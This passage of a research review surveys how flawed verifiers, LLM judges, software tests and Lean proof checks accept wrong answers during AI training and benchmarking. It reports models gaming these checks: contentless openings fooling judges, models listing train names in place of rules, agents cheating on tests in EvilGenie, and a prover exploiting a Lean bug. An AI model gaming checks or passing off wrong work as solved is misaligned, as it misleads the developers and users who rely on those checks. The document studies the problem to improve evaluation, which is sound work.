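Ranking these checks by f measured before training would have put some of them in the wrong order. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of accepted numbers by allowing only errors above the right answer, or only errors below it. This lowered the initial f but made the results worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A one-sided range seems to teach a model to overestimate or underestimate.

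False rejects, even extreme ones, were much less harmful. When the check rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though late.

The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task is narrow, and the researchers chose triggers that the models could mostly find. The results show what an exploitable error can do, but they don't measure how often real checks contain one.

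### Judges and rules that models learned to satisfy

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such an error, which they found by accident. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock openings that usually precede a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single opening made up 94% of the answers.

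Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty or formulaic responses to a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted them at these average rates:

| Judge | Contentless answers accepted |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% |

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The larger Qwen judge was much easier to fool than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't make a judge hard to fool. A developer who measured f on ordinary wrong answers would have missed the problem, because models hardly ever submit an opening with nothing after it until training rewards it.

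Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with a pass-or-fail judge, in which five of ten otherwise identical runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Exact rule-based checks can have the same weakness. In the logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The check confirms only that the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it contains no rule.

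To count these lists, the researchers renamed the trains and tested each answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list doesn't. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano passed the original check without a real rule 184 times and found a real rule for about 3%, so around 96% of its accepted answers were false accepts. GPT-5 passed without a real rule 4 times in all 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 Mini never did so when set to reason briefly, but did 32 times at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the highest.

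Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with checked answers, because models trained without it never produced such lists. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the team had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and because OLMo-3 7B and 32B produced no lists despite having this training. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of it, produced 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one against the original check and the other against the check with renamed trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy's answers scored the same on both checks. Then its score kept rising on the original check but levelled off on the other. After 500 steps, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy never developed a gap. They did one run per check, but the result shows that 250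 steps without a gap don't rule out an exploitable error.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang's results suggest the opposite. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, five times with the original tests and five times with the extra tests from MBPP+. On average, each task has about three original tests and about 105 extra ones. He kept everything else the same and chose the main analysis in advance.

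After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. The share of false accepts among rewarded programs didn't grow during training. It didn't grow in two other model families either, or when Zhang doubled the training length.

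The likely reason is that these errors have no common trigger. A phrase that fools a judge works on every question, so training rewards the same habit thousands of times, whereas a bug that three weak tests miss usually gets through on only one task. All 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest source were different. Models also made most of the same mistakes before training, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

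This result doesn't show that weak tests are generally safe to train on. Training improved accuracy on new MBPP tasks by only 2 to 3 points, so better tests had little room to make a difference. About half of the apparent false accepts were not clear bugs, for example because the extra tests were at fault. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were weak, the models trained on the original tests ended up 1.6 points behind, though five tasks accounted for most of that gap and the other model families didn't clearly reproduce it. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

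Training can help even when f is high. Some of the checks that Xu and colleagues measured accepted most wrong answers, yet ordinary GRPO training with the checks still produced modest gains. The average share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 rose from 46.9% to 48.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.9% to 48.3% for Qwen3-8B. A method that learned only from rejections reached 52.9% and 52.1%, respectively. That fits the explanation here, since training can't make a false accept more likely if it doesn't reward passing. But one right answer in 16 is a lenient measure, and it doesn't show whether accepted answers became more reliable.

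Many models never find an available way to cheat. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which eight models could overwrite the program that tested them, but only two learned to do so. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. A little prior training on cheating can change the outcome. When researchers first trained six models on data in which 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, two started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

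Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The direct comparisons by Egashira and colleagues support this well, but the broader evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes behaved quite differently from Qwen models of similar size. It collapsed under random errors that Qwen tolerated, but did not learn a trick that Qwen learned.

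The same mechanism is why people worry that training a model against a misalignment detector teaches the model to pass the detector. Using the detector only for validation would avoid this.

### Reusing a test set

People run adaptive searches too. A researcher submits a model to a benchmark, looks at the score, changes the model and submits again. Even if every test is correct, the researcher gradually learns from the scores which answers do well on this particular set of tests.

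The counting argument for large search spaces shows how much learning from verdicts can matter. Suppose someone tries 1,000 programs from a list fixed in advance, and wants a 95% chance that no program with an error rate of 10% or more passes every test. About 100 tests are enough. If each program instead depends on all the earlier pass-or-fail verdicts, there are up to 2^1000 possible histories after 1,000 verdicts, and each could lead to a different final program. The formula then gives about 7,000 tests. First-pass search avoids this increase because every verdict before the first pass is a fail, so there is only one possible history.

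*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how somebody could climb a public leaderboard without learning anything. On a test set with 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the competitor submits sets of random answers, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each set kept is right on about 50.4% of the labels on average, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

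| Random guesses submitted | Best single guess scores about | Majority vote scores about | Either scores on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71% | 50% |

Picking the best of 10,000 guesses inflates the score by about 2 points, while combining them according to their scores inflates it by 21. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that a similar problem arises when an analyst uses the test data to help choose a model's variables. The model can then score well above chance even if none of the variables is related to the labels. They also showed that adding carefully chosen noise to the answers the analyst gets from the test data allows many more questions before the data become misleading. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

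Researchers have reused some image benchmarks for years without these protections, which could have badly inflated the published scores. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images for two such benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

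The pattern of losses doesn't fit overfitting. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and an improvement on the old test set usually meant a larger improvement on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

The two results are compatible because the theory covers the worst case. The leaderboard attack builds its answers entirely out of test scores, whereas image researchers train their models on separate data and use the test scores mainly to choose between them. Choosing inflates scores much less. For 1,000 models fixed in advance and a test set of 50,000 images, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that no score is inflated by more than about 1 percentage point. Researchers also tend to build on the few results that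 set a record, which is roughly what Blum and Hardt's leaderboard enforces. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, so 1,000 models provide fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a high score by luck.

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts much more intensively. Each run by Egashira and colleagues used 128,000 of them to update the model's parameters. Every question was new, so the models couldn't have overfitted to particular test questions. Instead, they learned to write "python", which exploited a fault in the check that was the same on every question. Testing on new questions can reveal overfitting to old ones, but it won't reveal this kind of exploit if the same check marks the answers.

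## Software tests: how many passing programs are wrong

Researchers have looked hardest for false accepts among coding agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of an issue and a copy of the project, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. The agent doesn't see these tests. If they all pass, the issue counts as solved.

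Later checks have rejected 1% to 20% of the patches that passed. Both figures come from the same set of patches, so the range reflects differences between the checks more than differences between the agents.

### Running the tests that already exist

SWE-bench runs only the test files changed in the developers' fix, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed. Counting them as failures lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

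Existing tests can't catch a mistake that nobody has written a test for. The researchers therefore built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the other way round. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches. The projects' own tests had missed the difference in 215 of these patches.

One of the issues came from SymPy, a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was switched off, SymPy failed to create a point because it mistook the point's real coordinates for imaginary ones. The developers corrected the way SymPy recognises imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch, like many of GenProg's, passed the tests by removing a feature. It skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

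Other differences are harder to judge, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be acceptable. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

If those 77 are typical, about 74 of the 260 are incorrect. Adding the 23 patches that only the existing tests caught gives about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches that found 12.75% to be incorrect despite passing, which is near the bottom of this range.

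### Writing tests to catch wrong patches

The 20% figure comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, who wrote new tests for all 500 issues with the help of GPT-5. The model saw the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, and worked in stages:

- It wrote tests for unusual cases, then loosened any that seemed to depend on details of the developers' fix.
- A program found the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and the model wrote tests for lines that no test had run.
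- The model wrote faulty versions of the fix that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. It had 394 issues marked as solved and kept 311, so the new tests rejected about 21% of its passes.

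Picking the highest of 30 scores doesn't explain much of TRAE's fall. Its score might have contained more luck than the others, but the top five agents lost 14.4 points on average, about the same as all 30.

An earlier project, UTBoost, had also added tests to the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues ran both UTBoost's tests and their own on the same patches. The last row of the table leaves out 53 issues whose new tests were at first too strict.

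| Tests added | Issues where a passing patch then failed | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 issues | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |

A developer who had only the UTBoost tests might have concluded that the original tests were nearly perfect. Most of the drop in scores in SWE-ABS came from the first stage, which alone lowered them by 10.3 points. Adding tests for lines that hadn't been run brought the drop to 11.3 points, and the faulty versions accounted for the rest.

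The gap between Wang and colleagues' 7.8% and SWE-ABS's 19.78% has at least two causes. Wang and colleagues used tests that developers had already written, mostly for other parts of the project. SWE-ABS aims its tests at the behaviour the patch was supposed to change. It examined 100 of the patches it rejected and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. The patches also came from different agents, three in Wang and colleagues' study and 30 in SWE-ABS, most of them newer. Neither study ran both sets of tests on the same patches, so it's unclear how much each cause contributes.

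Harder problems don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The best agent had solved only 45.89% of the benchmark's issues.

All these figures come from rescoring old patches. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass, but rerunning the search with those tests is a different experiment. The agents would write new patches, and some of those might pass too.

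### Do stricter tests reject good patches?

A test written by someone who has seen the developers' fix may require details that are not in the issue. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 issues and found this fault in 53 of them. They revised or removed the faulty tests before calculating the 19.78%.

They describe 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, as a false-negative rate, but as Wu and colleagues note, it's the share of issues that had a faulty new test. The study doesn't measure the share of good patches that the tests wrongly reject, which could be higher or lower.

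Leaving out the 53 issues whose tests needed correcting still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, so those tests can't explain most of the result. However, these issues make up about a tenth of the benchmark but nearly a quarter of the rejections, even after the corrections. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or some of the new tests may still be too strict.

Some rejections depend on how a reviewer interprets the issue. One issue asked for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, which matters if somebody has entered it as a number. The original tests used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. SWE-ABS counts them all as wrong. The researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call this an unstated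 requirement.

Language models also write tests that are wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran 105 generated tests against the developers' fixes, and 65 failed. One expected a Django function to decode special characters that it should encode. SWE-ABS removes mistakes like this one by discarding tests that the developers' fix fails, but this doesn't remove tests that accept the developers' fix and reject a different, equally good patch.

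*TestJack* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by relying on the instructions given to the agent. One language-model agent audits a passing patch with new tests, and a second reviews those tests without using the developers' fix to decide what is required. The method also runs the benchmark's tests on the unrepaired program, because a test that passes there provides no evidence about the repair. If a requirement depends on background knowledge that the instructions leave out, the audit can report a fault in the instructions instead of the patch. The result still depends on how the two agents interpret the instructions.

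The benchmark's original tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and reported in February 2026 that 59.4% of the audited issues had flawed tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue. They found tests that required a particular implementation and others that checked for things the issue hadn't asked for.

OpenAI chose issues that models solved on some runs but not others, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 flawed issues it found already make up 16% of the benchmark. False rejects of this kind lower an agent's score. Stricter tests correct only false accepts, which raise the score, so TRAE's 62.20% is not necessarily its true success rate.

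### Searching for a wrong patch that passes

The agents in these studies were trying to fix the issue. To find out what a deliberate search could get past the tests, Rajan took 49 issues from SWE-bench Verified and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass while changing the program's behaviour.

The model got one attempt per issue, then two more rounds in which it could use the records of its earlier failures. It apparently succeeded on 9 issues (18.4%) in the first round and on 14 (28.5%) by the end. The issues, tests and model were the same throughout, so the rise comes from the search.

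If each of three independent attempts had an 18.4% chance of success on every issue, the model would have succeeded on about 46% of the issues. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some tests are easy to get past and others are very hard, as with the public program tests in Iyengar's data. The experiment doesn't show whether the later successes came from the failure records or from having more attempts.

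Rajan later corrected the total by running the passing patches and the developers' fixes and comparing their behavior. He found that on 3 of the 14 issues the model had written only a correct fix, which leaves 11 issues, or 22.4%. At most 9 of these can have come from the first round, so the later rounds still added at least 2. Gupta and Joshi cite the uncorrected figures of 18.4% and 28.5%.

The corrected figure also depends on what counts as wrong. A human reviewer confirmed a wrong patch for 8 of the 49 issues, but only 4 issues had a patch that went wrong on an input the issue itself mentioned. The sample is small and covers 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

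A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the issues when given 30 lines of the developers' fix and on 32.0% without them. Without those lines, 28 of its 91 passing patches were copies of the developers' fix, perhaps because the model had memorized the fix in training or because the fix was the shortest way to pass.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 19.78% from SWE-ABS, which is a share of patches written by agents trying to solve an issue. Rajan's figures are shares of issues for which a wrong patch could be found. An issue can have a wrong patch that passes even if no agent ever submits one.

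Rajan first reported that 134 models and agents scored about 14 points higher on the issues with weak tests than on the others, which would suggest they benefited from false accepts. He later found that randomly chosen issues could produce a gap that large, so the gap isn't evidence that they did.

Ordinary attempts to improve a patch can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 issues, a tool wrote tests from each issue's description, and a language model revised its patches when they failed those tests. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests, which the model hadn't seen.

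| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | After revision | GPT-4o, first patches | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated tests | 229 | 251 | 176 | 198 |
| Also pass the unseen tests | 179 | 187 | 118 | 127 |
| Fail the unseen tests | 50 (21.8%) | 64 (25.5%) | 58 (33.0%) | 71 (35.9%) |

After revision, each model had 22 more passing patches, but most of the increase was false accepts. Claude's count of good patches rose by only 8, whereas 179 of its first 229 passing patches were good. GPT-4o's count rose by 9. The share of good patches would fall somewhat even without any learning, because the issues left after the first attempt are harder. The models were also changing their patches to suit the tests, and these totals don't separate the two effects.

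### Newer benchmarks

In the latest version of his study, Rajan attacked four benchmarks released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually made one attempt at each task with only the information an agent would get, and another after reading the tests. Rajan counted an attack as successful only if the result failed an extra test or a corrected grader that accepted the reference solution.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks where a wrong solution passed |
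|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

SWE-bench Pro V2 did worst, although its developers had spent 404 hours repairing the original benchmark. In another 35 of its tasks, Rajan couldn't determine whether a passing patch was wrong. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two unsafe inputs used in the tests. The two Terminal-Bench releases did much better, and the model passed their tests with wrong solutions only after reading them.

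However, a failed attack doesn't show that a check is sound. For 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan took the correct outputs, damaged them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows in a table and its lowest value, so it accepted a table with the locations missing. The model's one-shot attacks had found none of these five faults. An hour-long attack by a coding agent also failed on the four of these tasks it finished.

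What a benchmark allows can also differ a lot from what agents submit. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE 1.1. He ran each one alongside the reference solution and narrowed down the differences in stages:

- 542 patches (40.3%) behaved differently on something the instructions required.
- Two language models both judged 47 of those patches wrong (3.5% of the total).
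- A stricter review by a language model confirmed 12 (0.9%), called 20 harmless and was unsure about 15.

*TestJack* reports a much higher figure for DeepSWE, rejecting 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan regards his own 0.9% as a lower bound and notes that *TestJack* examined different models and attempts and used a different rule for confirming errors. The 43.5% is close to the 40.3% from Rajan's first stage. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the two methods may differ less in how often they find patches behaving differently than in which differences they count as errors.

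Neither the 0.9% nor the 43.5% therefore shows how often current agents submit wrong patches. A user who wants one number has to decide first whether an unclear difference counts against the patch.

### Unstated requirements and cheating

People don't always agree on that either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from older repair systems, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). The developers didn't maintain the projects, so they may have lacked knowledge that would have settled some cases. In others, the intent may never have been written down. In a separate inspection of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, 10% of the descriptions left out information needed for a solution, such as a required name or exact wording.

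Agents can also make tests pass in ways that nobody would accept, however loosely the task was described. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents for this. It found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4. All three agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, showed some kind of misaligned behaviour.

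A language model acting as a judge was very good at spotting the unambiguous cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent hardly improved detection. One possible reason is that hidden tests reject honest mistakes and deliberate tricks alike, while a judge can distinguish them by reading the code. The distinction doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the program works. It matters more to a developer training the agent, because a trick that works on one task may work on many others.

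## Proof checkers and statements that miss the question

Software tests try a program on some of its possible inputs, whereas a proof assistant checks every step of an argument. Lean, which many AI projects use, is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks whether each proof establishes its theorem and is almost never wrong.

But the theorem is a formal statement that a person or, often, a language model has translated from an ordinary mathematical question. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel doesn't check the translation, or whether the original question made sense. A valid proof of a mistranslated question is a false accept, because the kernel has correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement.

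The false-accept rate f therefore varies a lot between problems. It is close to zero if the formal statement is faithful, but if the statement is flawed, nearly every proof that passes may miss the question. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal language and then tries to prove them. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. The errors probably came mostly from the translation, since few can arise elsewhere when the proof is formal.

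### A contradiction in the assumptions

CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, includes one about an endless repeating word W made of the letters a and b. A word has period M if moving every letter M places leaves it unchanged, so "ababab…" has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on. The problem supposes that the smallest period, N, is greater than 2^n and asks for a proof that at least n shorter words have a certain property. An early Lean version made these assumptions, here put into words:

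```
1. N is greater than 2^n, and n is at least 1
2. W has period N
3. for every whole number M below N, W does not have period M
```

The third assumption was meant to make N the smallest period. But M can be 0, and every word has period 0, because moving the letters zero places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model-generated proof that works like this:

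```
N is greater than 0             (from 1)
W does not have period 0        (from 3, with M = 0)
W has period 0                  (true of every word)
these contradict each other, so the conclusion holds
```

The proof never uses the property in the question, and the same four lines would prove that no words have it. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. CombiBench has since corrected the statement, which needed only the condition that M is above 0.

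A search is likely to find this four-step proof long before a real one. Suppose a real proof takes 30 steps and the generator picks a suitable next step half the time. It would complete the four-step proof about once in 16 attempts and the real one about once in a billion. A search that tries short proofs first would also reach the contradiction first. Running the kernel more often or making it stricter wouldn't help.

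A missing condition can have the same effect. One exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version didn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. With p = 1, the subgroup contains only the identity, so it is normal.

Flawed statements matter most when the real problems are hard. Suppose 950 of 1,000 formal statements are faithful, the other 50 have a trivial proof that misses the question, and a prover finds all 50 of those proofs.

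| Faithful problems the prover solves | Real solutions | Trivial proofs | Accepted proofs that miss the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

### An audit of five benchmarks

To see how common such flaws are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions, which contain 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Neither count is an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and one problem can trigger several findings.

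Some of the proven defects make a problem impossible, while others can make it too easy. In 79 cases, the checker found values that satisfied the assumptions but made the conclusion false, so the theorem was unprovable. Another 199 findings, all in ProverBench, were statements declared as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A prover can cite an axiom, so the problem becomes too easy if the axiom supplies the hard part. The published totals don't break down the other 120 findings, which probably include many contradictory assumptions, the only other fault that the most serious group of checks covers.

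Most of the remaining 4,435 findings are warnings about Lean's arithmetic conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. The checker issues a warning when it can't prove that such a case never arises. In one problem, the price on day t is t² − 12t + 180, and the task is to find the day when it is 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. With natural numbers, 4 − 24 equals 0 and the price becomes 180, so the correct answer can't be proved. The researchers labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 of them to be real problems.

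An unprovable statement lowers a prover's score and wastes its attempts, but it doesn't produce a false accept. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too easy raise the score, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a repaired version of ProofNet. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a benchmark's overall score can look believable even if many of its statements are wrong.

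Automatic checks can't determine whether a statement captures what somebody meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models for this on 92 problems whose errors they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. The problems came from places with known errors, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher on an ordinary benchmark. Newer models may do better, but here a person still had to read each reported statement.

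### Gemini and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened at each stage:

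| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |

Aletheia's verifier is a language model that reads ordinary mathematical writing, so no proof assistant was involved. Of the answers it accepted, 31.5% were technically correct, and 6.5% also addressed the intended question. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 wrong answers. But if its formal statements had contained the same misreadings, 50 of the 63 remaining answers (79%) would still have missed the question. Feng and colleagues note that an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

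Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions used on Bloom's website, so it often used a different, legitimate meaning of a word such as "convolution". Providing the conventions might have prevented many of these errors, so a more careful project may get a figure lower than 79%.

Other problems were misstated, sometimes by Erdős himself. Problem 75 asks for a certain kind of infinite graph, a network of points and links. It should have required the graph to have ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Erdős left this condition out of a 1995 paper, and the website copied the problem accurately from there. Aletheia answered the problem as written, using a graph with more than ℵ₁ points. The answer wasn't trivial, and the team learned from outside experts that it addressed the wrong problem.

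Eight of the 13 remaining answers were already in the published literature, and three of the other five solved only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving open problems, because some of the 13 were literature searches and some of the 700 weren't really open.

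The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Most of the mathematicians who first sorted the answers weren't experts in the relevant fields and worked quickly, so they may have rejected some good ones. The table gives no false-reject rate for Aletheia's verifier, which had already discarded the answers to 488 problems.

Searches with Lean have run into the same difficulty. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 with a trivial proof because the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős meant. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the mistake until then. A surprisingly short proof can therefore be a sign that the formal statement is wrong, but someone has to read the proof to notice. The formal statement of another Erdős problem had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

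People who compile lists of open problems now look for such shortcuts. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture. Under the conjecture, the number of countable structures that satisfy a set of axioms is never strictly between the smallest infinity and the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, implies that no such number exists, so anyone who assumes it can prove this version of the conjecture immediately.

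Sometimes nobody knows exactly what the intent was. Problem 728 is the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone with no earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that when the work began, the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. A Lean proof can settle only one reading of such a problem, so somebody has to choose which one.

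### Loopholes in scoring code and proof software

Many mathematical searches use a numerical score instead of a formal proof. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, a language model rewrites code and a fixed program scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the scoring setup instead of finding real solutions. Some scoring code tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and some setups relied on answers from cheap language models.

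For example, suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the code tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at all of these points, so it passes, but it is negative on half of the interval. The test fails because its points are fixed, so the search can fit its answer to them. Ten points chosen at random would miss the negative values only about once in 1,000 tries.

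In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve also had to identify apparent perfect scores that came from weak tests or faulty scoring. But making the score stricter in the obvious way can hinder the search. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* found that a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched, because the distances showed when the search was getting closer.

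The proof checker Lean reported success on at least three "proofs" that it had not checked. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, produced them, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace them to a bug in `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a fact to complete the current step. They are a documented exception to the view in a survey, cited by Gupta and Joshi, that treats proof checkers as impossible to trick.

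In Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could fill a gap with a placeholder for a missing proof without reporting an error. Lean normally warns about placeholders later, but some proofs that used `apply?` this way also contained a second fault, involving infinite cardinal numbers, which made Lean stop before it reached the warning or the kernel. Lean reported no errors, so the proofs counted as successes. One was supposed to show that a × b is at most n for certain matrices, but it used `apply?` at the step that needed an argument.

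The kernel didn't accept a false proof here, because none reached it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Still, the two they print both convert whole numbers into cardinal numbers for no mathematical reason, which suggests that the model had learned a trick. The developers of Lean have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter program for evaluating proofs.

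### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough.

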